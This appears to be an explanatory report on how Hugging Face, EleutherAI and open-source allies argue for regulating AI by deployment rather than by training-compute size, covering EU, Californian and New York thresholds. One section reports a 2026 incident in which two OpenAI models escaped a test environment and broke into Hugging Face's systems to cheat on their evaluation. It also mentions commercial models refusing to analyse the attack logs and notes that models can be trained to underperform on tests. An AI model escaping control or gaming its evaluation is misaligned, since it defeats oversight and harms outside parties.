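# Hugging Face and open-source developers on regulating AI models by size or by deployment

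## Who are these advocates, and what does governing by size or by deployment mean?

Laws on artificial intelligence need a test for which models and companies they cover. For part of their rules, the European Union, California and New York each use the amount of computation used to train a model, and developers have more duties to the public or a regulator above a set amount. Another kind of test depends on what happens after training: what people use a model for, how they get it and how many people use it. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, has argued for several years that most duties should depend on how a model is used and released. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and several open-source software organisations argue much the same.

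All of these advocates release their work publicly or help others do so. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve, and anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. Companies such as OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, sometimes along with its training data and code. A rule that assumes a company controls every copy of its model affects open-weight developers differently, because they don't control the copies other people have downloaded.

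### The organisations and the people

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that his company would buy the platform, which he said had more than 18 million users and hosted more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. Hugging Face also employs researchers who write on policy. It describes this work as a joint effort of its researchers, engineers and lawyers, separate from any communications department. Its public list of policy materials has 36 items from June 2022 to March 2026, including comments on three successive drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and a response to a US Commerce Department proposal on reporting requirements for advanced models and computing clusters.

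Four people from Hugging Face recur in this debate. Clément Delangue, a co-founder, testified to a US House committee in June 2023 and was still chief executive in December 2026. Margaret Mitchell gave a statement to a US Senate forum in November 2023 as the company's chief ethics scientist. She had earlier co-led Google's ethical AI team and helped to invent the model card, a short public document on what a model is for and how well it works. Irene Solaiman gave evidence to the British House of Lords the same month as head of global policy. She had previously worked at OpenAI on the staged release of GPT-2. Yacine Jernite, a machine-learning researcher, has led the company's work on machine learning and society. He also helped to organise BigScience, the volunteer collaboration that built the open multilingual model BLOOM in 2022.

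EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open, and became a non-profit institute in 2023. It publishes models, training data and testing software, mostly for researchers. The usual allies took part in earlier disputes over software and copyright. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts much of the world's open-source code. Creative Commons writes the licences under which people share text and images. LAION is a German non-profit that released large image datasets for training, and Open Future is a European think tank on digital commons. In July 2023, all of these allies except Mozilla published a joint paper with Hugging Face and EleutherAI on the draft EU AI Act.

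### What "size" can mean

People use "size" to mean at least four quantities. The simplest is the number of parameters, which for most purposes means the number of weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. (FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works, would be the car's speed.) Training cost measures the same effort in money. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a compute figure with a cost of more than $100 million. The fourth quantity is the developer's annual revenue, which two American states now use even though it describes the company rather than the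 model.

For the most common kind of model a rule of thumb links parameters to compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about 4 more.

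According to Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models, the 405B version was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports. The smallest model in the release has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The larger model took about fifty times the computation because it has about fifty times the parameters and was trained on nearly the same amount of text.

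That proportion does not hold for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion on each token, and only those 37 billion go into the formula. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer parameters. A law based on parameter count would therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from one based on compute.

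The formula also covers just one training run. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for what to include, and that most estimates count only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. The EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the computation used to generate artificial training data. A developer near a threshold therefore cannot determine its legal position from the formula alone.

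### Where the lines are, and which are in force

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law presumes that a model needs extra oversight. The two Llama models compare with the main thresholds as follows.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Llama 3.1 8B (7 × 10^23) | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI model | 10^23 (indicative) | Above | Above | Duties apply since August 2025 |
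| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Below | Above | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Below | Below | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Below | Below | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Below | Below | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The lower European threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025 to help developers judge whether they have a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, which the Act describes as one that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The threshold is low enough that an 8-billion-parameter model that runs on a good laptop exceeds it sevenfold. Most of EleutherAI's own models fall below it. The largest in its Pythia series, with 12 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, took roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The higher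 threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. Above it, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from high-impact capabilities, and also requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Models already on the market when the duties began, as both Llamas were, have until August 2027 to comply.

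The first compute threshold in the United States came in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens and would have needed about 41 trillion to exceed that threshold. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

The states then adopted the same number. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes this version as closer to the Californian law than before, including in its key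 definitions. The New York act is not yet in effect, although some press coverage in November treated it as if it were. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, a copy of the codified definitions, marks them as effective on 1 January 2027. Registration has opened, and the state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Illinois has also passed a frontier law, SB 315, which starts in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). So two size-based regimes, the European and the Californian, bind developers in December 2026, and two more are weeks or months away.

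These state laws are frontier rules, which place duties only on developers of the most capable or most expensively trained models. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses two measures of size, training compute and revenue. Anyone who trains a foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks) with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments, file a disclosure statement with the state and help pay for the office that reads it. Only large frontier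 developers face civil penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The New York act covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a material contribution to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The act's paperwork requirements are fairly light. A developer may publish the required facts in a model card, a format that Mitchell helped devise and that open-model developers have filled in voluntarily for years.

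### What "deployment" can mean

Deployment means putting a model into service for users, as distinct from training it or publishing its weights. People who want to regulate deployment may mean any of several things by it.

By "deployment", some advocates mean the purpose a model is used for. Suppose an employer uses Llama 3.1 8B to rank job applications. No frontier rule applies, since the model is more than a hundred times too small. But the EU AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, regardless of how much computation the model needed. Duties that depend on a model's purpose in this way are use-based obligations. The Act contains both approaches, and the dispute over it has been about how much to rely on each.

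Others use "deployment" to mean the form of access. A developer can keep a model for internal use, offer it through a chat window, sell programmers access through an API, let anyone download the weights, or publish the weights together with data and code. Solaiman describes these options as a gradient, with different risks and opportunities for outside scrutiny at each step. Under the New York act, to "deploy" a frontier model includes making it available to a third party for modification or copying, which covers publishing the weights. For open-source developers, though, uploading a file and running a service are separate activities, usually done by different people.

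The last meaning is reach, or how many people or organisations a model serves or affects. European law already allows the Commission to consider reach when designating a model as posing systemic risk. One criterion it may use is whether the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reach can differ greatly from training compute, because a model trained with little compute may end up in thousands of products while one trained with much more stays in a laboratory. Reach is also hard to measure for open-weight models, the ones at issue here. A company that sells access can count its customers, but the publisher of an open-weight model can count downloads, and one download may go unused or serve a million people.

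Regulating by size and regulating by deployment differ in timing as much as in subject matter. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, so a regulator can know about a model before anyone has used it. What a model is used for and how widely it is used become clear only later, when nobody can recall a model whose weights have been openly released.

### What the advocates stand to gain

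Hugging Face hosts open models for free and earns money from paid services around them, so a rule that led developers to publish fewer models would hurt its business. EleutherAI has no product to sell, though Hugging Face was among its donors when it became an institute. GitHub's owner, Microsoft, hosts open code but also sells access to closed models, so its interest is less clear.

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, put the price at about 86 times revenue, which implies sales of about $150 million a year. Nvidia sells the chips on which most models run, and Huang called Nvidia the largest contributor of open models and data to the platform. He promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia hardware. Nvidia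 appears to see regulation as a threat to what it is buying. *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, lists a new risk factor about government restrictions on open-source models.

The deal has not closed. It still needed regulators' clearance as of 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Reuters reported that the US Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) noted that CNBC had separately confirmed the inquiry.

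Every item on Hugging Face's policy list predates the announcement, so Nvidia was an investor in the company but did not own it when its staff made these arguments. Ownership would change how the New York act applies to Hugging Face if it trained a frontier model. The act regulates companies that train such models, not those that only host them. Hugging Face's present revenue is below the act's $500 million threshold for large frontier developers, but the act includes affiliates' revenue. As an Nvidia subsidiary, Hugging Face would therefore become a large frontier developer once it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

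## Why do they think training compute is the wrong trigger?

Hugging Face and its allies say that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and that models far below any compute threshold cause much of the harm people suffer now. They also say that rules for frontier models steer safety work towards speculative dangers.

### Compute as a guide to capability

In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for comments on models with widely available weights, including on whether the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order would stay useful in the long term. Hugging Face replied in March that no single variable would give "robust insight to model capability". "Thresholds should not be singular hardlines," it wrote, and it listed enforcement and verification among its other concerns. In the same answer,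 Hugging Face still treated size as relevant, calling for extra scrutiny, including cybersecurity audits, of models that need a great deal of cloud computing because of their size or number of users.

Compute thresholds assume that more compute makes a model more capable and that a more capable model is riskier. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) disputes both assumptions. Cohere is a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, and its primer draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who led the company's research arm at the time.

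It argues that developers can improve a model with little extra training compute by cleaning the data, fine-tuning the model, giving it tools or changing its architecture. It points out that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and that its own Aya 23 8B outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

These comparisons overstate the case against compute thresholds, because they use parameter counts and the laws use compute. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23, roughly a fifth as much, although it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. That is also more than BLOOM, which took about 4 × 10^23. Still, Meta released Llama 3 only seven months after Falcon 180B, and a fivefold saving in compute in that time is a real problem for any fixed threshold.

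Cohere says a model's risk also depends on its training data, its safety training and the setting in which it is used. A model that searches a historical archive poses different dangers from a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes. Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage alone, regardless of whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. It also warns that developers may keep training compute just under the threshold and improve the model by other means.

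Defenders of thresholds accept much of this criticism. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Heim and Koessler (2024) call compute "an imperfect proxy for risk" and argue that it should serve only as an initial filter. Models above the threshold would get a closer look, and evaluations and risk assessments would then determine which safeguards each model needs.

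Compute is a practical filter. Developers have to estimate it before training anyway, to budget for chips. Using less of it generally makes the model worse, whereas a developer can adjust a benchmark score without changing much else. A cloud provider can check the total without seeing the data or the model's design. Compute also tracks cost, which Heim and Koessler put at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so most universities and start-ups fall outside the rules.

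In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that would have given officials early notice of large AI models. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), developers would have reported every quarter on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their plans for the next six months. The rule would also have covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

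Hugging Face filed comments on the proposal that October. In March it had told the NTIA that governments should start with voluntary reporting, and that developers should disclose which reproducible evaluations they had run rather than the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) based the proposal on Biden's executive order, and the proposal lost that basis when President Trump revoked the order.

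The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, later published an outside study of the EU threshold, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which answers Hooker's essay point by point. Heim co-wrote it, so it is not independent of the GovAI paper, but Erben and colleagues concede more. They still rate training compute as the best available indicator of capability before deployment, but the link between the two has weakened because developers now gain more from later stages of training and from letting a model compute for longer as it answers. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually around 1% of pre-training compute. Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025.

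They also report that compute predicts average performance over many tasks but not performance on any one task, which is a serious limit because frontier laws target particular abilities, such as help with a biological weapon. Outside checking is also limited. A regulator can compare two estimates of a developer's compute and spot a mismatch but not a consistent lie, and about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

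Erben and colleagues would use the compute threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would review it twice a year. They recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 because 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Only a year earlier, Cohere had complained that few existing models reached the thresholds. Both now favour a threshold that changes as models advance, though Cohere would base it on benchmark scores. The case against a fixed number is therefore stronger than the case against using compute as a first filter, particularly in Europe, where the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

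### Harm from small models

Some harms need so little capability that a threshold would miss them even if it measured capability perfectly. When the NTIA asked which risks were the most severe and the most likely, Hugging Face named non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images or videos of real people made or shared without their consent. It said the most concerning models "fall well below proposed thresholds" and that organisations of medium means could train them from scratch.

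Training the first version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator from 2022, took at most 1.7 × 10^23 operations, about a sixtieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Its model card gives 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia's A100 chips, and Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 running at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

Adapting such a model takes far less compute. In 2025 Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants built to produce images of identifiable people, almost all of them women. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and making a variant took about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Civitai then banned models of real people, and in July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users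 had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had told the NTIA a year earlier that it acted against models trained to reproduce someone's likeness without consent.

Voice cloning also needs little compute. Chatterbox, an open model that Resemble AI released in 2025, has about 500 million parameters. Even if its developers had trained it on as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B, training would have taken about 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the lowest European threshold. But Hugging Face was less sure that open weights add much to the danger of voice cloning, because services that keep their weights private can do the same harm. Its example was ElevenLabs, a voice company that banned an account over fake audio of President Biden.

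Large companies' services can produce intimate images too. In January 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating the social network X after users used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. The case supports the advocates' view that access and reach matter more than training compute, and it also shows that the problem is not limited to small or open models.

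Compute thresholds may still serve their intended purpose. New York's act was designed to address catastrophic risk, not fake nude images, and a legislature can pass separate rules for specific harms. The Take It Down Act, which the United States adopted in May 2025, has no compute threshold. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

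Heim and Koessler weaken this reply a little by arguing that compute also indicates how widely people will use a model, and so how many people its biased outputs could affect. Image models with modest compute and millions of downloads are a clear exception. Still, harm below the compute threshold is mostly an argument for additional rules. It counts against frontier rules only if those rules divert attention from other harms. Cohere believes they do, and warns that safety teams will have to put "hypothetical and un-evidenced risks" ahead of bias and misinformation.

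### Speculative dangers and the European code

Hugging Face made that argument at length about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document on how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks. Jernite and Bruna Trevelin, a lawyer at Hugging Face, wrote the company's response, and Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) summarises their objections. The final code came out in July 2025.

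| Risk in the first draft | Hugging Face's objection | Place in the final code |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Recent research shows the danger is remote | Named risk |
| Large-scale persuasion and manipulation | Depends too much on context to test or reduce in the model itself | Named risk |
| Loss of control | Speculative, with no clear definition or account of how harm would occur | Named risk |
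| Automated use of AI in research | At best a factor in other risks | A capability that may contribute to risks |
| Cyber-offence | Better grounded, but hard to link to measurable features of a model | Named risk |
| Discrimination at scale | Better grounded, but hard to link to measurable features of a model | An example for developers to consider |

Jernite and Trevelin thought the drafters chose the risks on the list because several large developers had already published safety frameworks on them and could be expected to agree. In their view, this choice would hurt smaller developers, which rely on shared research, because there was little scientific consensus on these risks for such research to build on. A large company could assign its own staff to compliance.

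They expected most systemic harm to come from accidents, through "immature or inappropriate commercial deployment at unprecedented scales". They compared this to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from a security company disabled millions of Windows computers. AI could cause similar harm without an attacker or a model that escapes control. Many organisations might rely on the same AI system to write code for critical services, and it might make the same mistake for all of them. Or a government might trust a model to summarise people's histories and decide who gets unemployment benefit.

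Their alternative taxonomy grouped risks by how the harm comes about, so that each group pointed to a remedy:

- **Unsuitable deployment in critical settings.** Examples were widespread outages and the combined effect of several biased systems on the same people. They proposed research on formal verification, which uses mathematics to check that software does what it should.
- **Information security at scale.** As people tell chatbots more about themselves, a breach exposes more. The remedies included training models on less personal data and testing what they can infer about individuals.
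- **Abuse on a larger scale.** Hackers could use models to search huge amounts of data for leaked secrets and weaknesses. Developers could measure a model's performance on legitimate and hostile uses together, and use the same systems to warn victims.

Independent researchers would study these risks, perhaps coordinated by the scientific panel of the EU's AI Office, and developers would supply them with information.

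The accident scenario is plausible, and the first draft did neglect it. The claim that the list reflected large developers' priorities is less convincing, because the drafters could have taken most of the list from recital 110 of the AI Act. Hugging Face cites that recital for its references to major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors, but it also mentions weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, problems of human control and models that copy themselves. Hugging Face also gives no figures for how much work on everyday harms the list would displace. The final code kept four of the six risks. It treated automated research much as Jernite and Trevelin had suggested, but it dropped discrimination from the main list, although they had considered it one of the two better-grounded items.

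### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face was the victim of something close to the loss of control it had called speculative. *American models broke into Hugging Face* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on their own evaluation. Delangue called the incident "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News, 2026, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*), and his co-founder Thomas Wolf saw it as a wake-up call for the industry (Burnett, Pfeiffer and Yu, 2026, *AI executive calls OpenAI hacking event a wake-up call for the industry*).

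Delangue blamed the breach on engineering mistakes. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that he asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including complete records of what the models had done. He also drew a lesson about openness, and Stan quotes him as saying, "We defended ourselves with an open model." Commercial American models had refused to analyse the records of the attack because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own machines.

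That is good evidence that defenders benefit from open weights. If Delangue is right about the cause, the breach also resembles the unintentional failures that Jernite and Trevelin had warned about. But it happened during a test, before customers' use of the models was at issue. Duties that begin when a company puts a model into service would have come too late, whereas a rule that applies from training onwards can require secure testing. The incident therefore counts against relying on deployment alone. It doesn't prove that size-based rules work, since California's frontier law had already been in force for six months. The damage was also far below the level that New York's act calls catastrophic. After July 2026, though, it is hard to argue that there is no clear account of how loss of control would cause harm.

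### Tested capability as the trigger

A law could avoid the weaknesses of compute by imposing extra duties once tests showed that a model had a dangerous ability. In 2024 Hugging Face told the NTIA that evaluations should "eventually play a major role" but were not yet "mature or robust enough". It said that common benchmarks could mislead, that small differences in how testers ran them changed the scores, and that developers sometimes reported results for a different version of a model from the one they sold.

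That December, Jernite and Trevelin still doubted that anyone could usefully test a model for large-scale manipulation outside its context of use. In September 2025 Hugging Face commented on plans by the US standards agency, NIST, for standards on testing and evaluating AI. The standards were still being drafted, and taking part in that work does not mean accepting test scores as a legal trigger.

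Cohere is more willing to use tests. It suggests closer scrutiny of models that score in the top percentiles on a regularly updated set of benchmarks, with separate rankings for text, images and other outputs. Erben and colleagues see several difficulties with tests. Scores change with the wording of a question, and a developer can train a model to underperform. A failed test does not prove that an ability is absent, because testers may not have found how to bring it out. Tests also need a finished model, so they cannot give a regulator the early notice that compute does. Erben and colleagues suggest combining a varied set of benchmarks with compute. In the July breach, the two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, so a law that relied on test scores would also need tests that models could not subvert.

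## Do frontier rules make it harder to release models openly?

Even a well-chosen threshold can do damage if only companies with closed models can meet the duties above it. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face raised that objection to California's SB 1047 in 2024. A law might hold developers responsible for serious harm that their models later help to cause, including harm from copies that other people have modified. Open developers don't control those copies, so they can't guarantee that every one will stay safe. If the penalties are severe enough, they will keep the weights private.

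### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2024) analysis of the June version. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Such harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon, or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

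Before release, the developer had to assess the model for such harm and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. The state's attorney general could seek up to 10% of the development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million, those maximums are $10 million and $30 million.

"Derivatives" included unmodified copies, copies connected to other software, and copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. Above that amount, whoever did the fine-tuning became the responsible developer. The original developer therefore had to vouch for changes that used almost a third of the computation threshold for training a covered model.

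The committee supported the bill and called its requirements "not onerous", but it doubted that developers could meet this one. The legislature's analysts thus largely agreed with open developers on the hardest step of their argument. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. According to an unconfirmed leak, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

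In a letter to Wiener on 8 August 2024, published by Mozilla (2024), the three organisations asked for a fuller definition of "reasonable assurance", which the bill explained only as something short of full or practical certainty. They especially objected to having to name tests that would prove derivatives safe. They argued that the developer of a word processor can't guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note, and that developers of open models could control their users only by invading their privacy. They also predicted that start-ups, researchers and universities would soon pass the compute threshold. They wanted the law to require regular updates to the threshold, in consultation with open-source developers among others, but did not ask California to abandon it.

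Jeremy Howard, who runs the research company Answer.AI, used the same comparison. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, he argued that if the law makes the creators of general-purpose tools liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will create them. He also expected safety to suffer, because fewer outsiders would be able to examine models and find their faults. He wanted California to regulate the use of AI in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, rather than its development.

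The word-processor comparison is a sound objection to a vague guarantee but not to safety testing. A word processor lets a blackmailer do little more than a pen would, whereas SB 1047 was about models that might greatly increase someone's ability to kill. The June version also excluded harm from information that was already publicly accessible. Howard's alternative has a gap too, because rules on use can bind a hospital or a police force but do little to restrain someone who downloads a model to commit a crime.

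Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face was more sympathetic to the bill. He told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that its aim of making developers more accountable was "definitely in line with the positions we've expressed". But he complained that its drafters had misunderstood who trains models. Large companies do, but so do public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers, whose models he called indispensable to the scientific understanding of AI.

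### Would it have caught small developers?

The $100 million cost floor addresses most of the concern about start-ups and universities. From 2027 a new state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the floor, so models would have dropped out of the bill's scope as computing became cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model just above the compute threshold might already have fallen outside the bill.

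Jernite's point has some merit here, because the bill valued computing at market prices. A coalition with a large grant of time on a public supercomputer could have reached $100 million without spending that money. No such coalition was close, though. Volunteers trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer with about 1/250 of the bill's computing threshold.

The bill's supporters also pointed out that the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so nobody would have had to build a kill switch into downloadable weights. Developers would still have had to give the assurance about derivatives. Wiener told critics that the attorney general could sue only if a developer had neglected safety and a catastrophe had followed, though the June text also allowed action against an imminent threat to public safety. No Llama model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations.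 Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released two weeks before the letter, took just over a third of that amount.

Later that August, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take "reasonable care" and dropped the proposed agency. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because of an objection similar to Howard's, that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone would use them in a high-risk setting.

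The state laws that followed rely mainly on publication and incident reports, which an open developer can manage. A 2025 State Senate version of New York's bill would have counted harm by other people against a developer only if the developer's activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely.

Some open-weight models are now above the European systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, including Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion tokens, which took about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. xAI's Grok 2, whose weights the company released in 2025, is also estimated to be above the threshold. All three models are well below 10^26. Newer open-weight models may have passed 10^26, but outsiders often can't tell. When the research group Epoch AI compiled a list of models above 10^25, several developers had published too little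 for a direct estimate.

The letter's forecast that many models would cross the threshold may still come true. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. New York's act sets no minimum cost, so it would cover a small company that trained one of these models, but the company would have only the act's lighter duties and would not face civil penalties.

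The signatories feared a threshold that would catch too many developers, while Hugging Face had told the NTIA five months earlier that the most concerning models fell below the proposed thresholds. Both can be right, because a threshold that is a poor proxy for risk can catch a harmless research model and miss an image generator that people use for abuse. But the two complaints would require opposite changes, since raising the threshold spares researchers and misses more harmful models. They also concern different harms, with the signatories addressing mass casualties and Hugging Face mostly intimate images, so together they don't settle where a frontier law should set its threshold.

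### The European exemption

Europe came close to adopting a rule with no size limit. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed an Article 28b for the AI Act, with duties for every foundation model, however small. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and four allies objected in their joint paper, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They counted several hundred open models that met Parliament's definition, and explained why volunteers could not carry out some of the duties:

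- **Quality management.** A formal system needs a finished product to set standards for and staff who know the law. A typical volunteer project has neither.
- **Independent audits.** Hiring specialists is expensive, and outside experts can already examine an open model.
- **Energy records.** Only the owner of a computing cluster can measure what it consumes, and open projects usually borrow theirs.
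- **Ten years of documentation.** Someone has to keep the files, and EleutherAI itself had no legal existence for nearly three years.

The coalition accepted other duties for every foundation model in service or on the market: risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and transparency. It wanted the heavier duties to apply only to models that were commercially deployed or that reached "a particular threshold meriting additional scrutiny". The EU's AI Office would set and review the threshold. The coalition did not say what the threshold should measure, so it was not endorsing training compute. But in 2023 Hugging Face and EleutherAI saw some kind of threshold as protection for open developers.

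They got much of this in the final Act. Developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open licence, along with its weights and details of its design, don't have to prepare the technical documentation that others must provide to regulators and to companies that build on their models. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. Open Future, one of the paper's signatories, cites Articles 53(2) and 54(6) for these exemptions. Open developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

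The exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk. Developers who release such models openly have the same duties as closed developers, including keeping the model secure. The EU's 2026 simplification of the Act left these duties unchanged, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice have to protect the weights only until they publish or delete them, because securing a model makes little sense once anyone can download it.

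The lower threshold, which determines whether a model counts as general-purpose, matters more to small developers. In spring 2025 the European Commission consulted on setting it at 10^22 FLOP for models that generate text or images. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reported the Commission's preliminary view that compute was "an imperfect proxy" but the best measure for legal certainty. Hugging Face responded to the consultation that May. The Commission's final threshold of 10^23 FLOP excludes EleutherAI's largest Pythia model, which the draft threshold would have included.

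The size thresholds protect small open developers far better than Article 28b would have. BLOOM could have used twenty times as much computation and stayed below the systemic-risk threshold. Companies such as Meta and Nvidia face the full duties when they publish their largest models.

Small developers could still suffer indirectly, because many of them build on those large models. Fine-tuning an existing model costs a fraction of training a new one, a point made in the 2023 paper itself. If frontier rules led large companies to stop publishing weights, researchers and start-ups would lose the models they start from.

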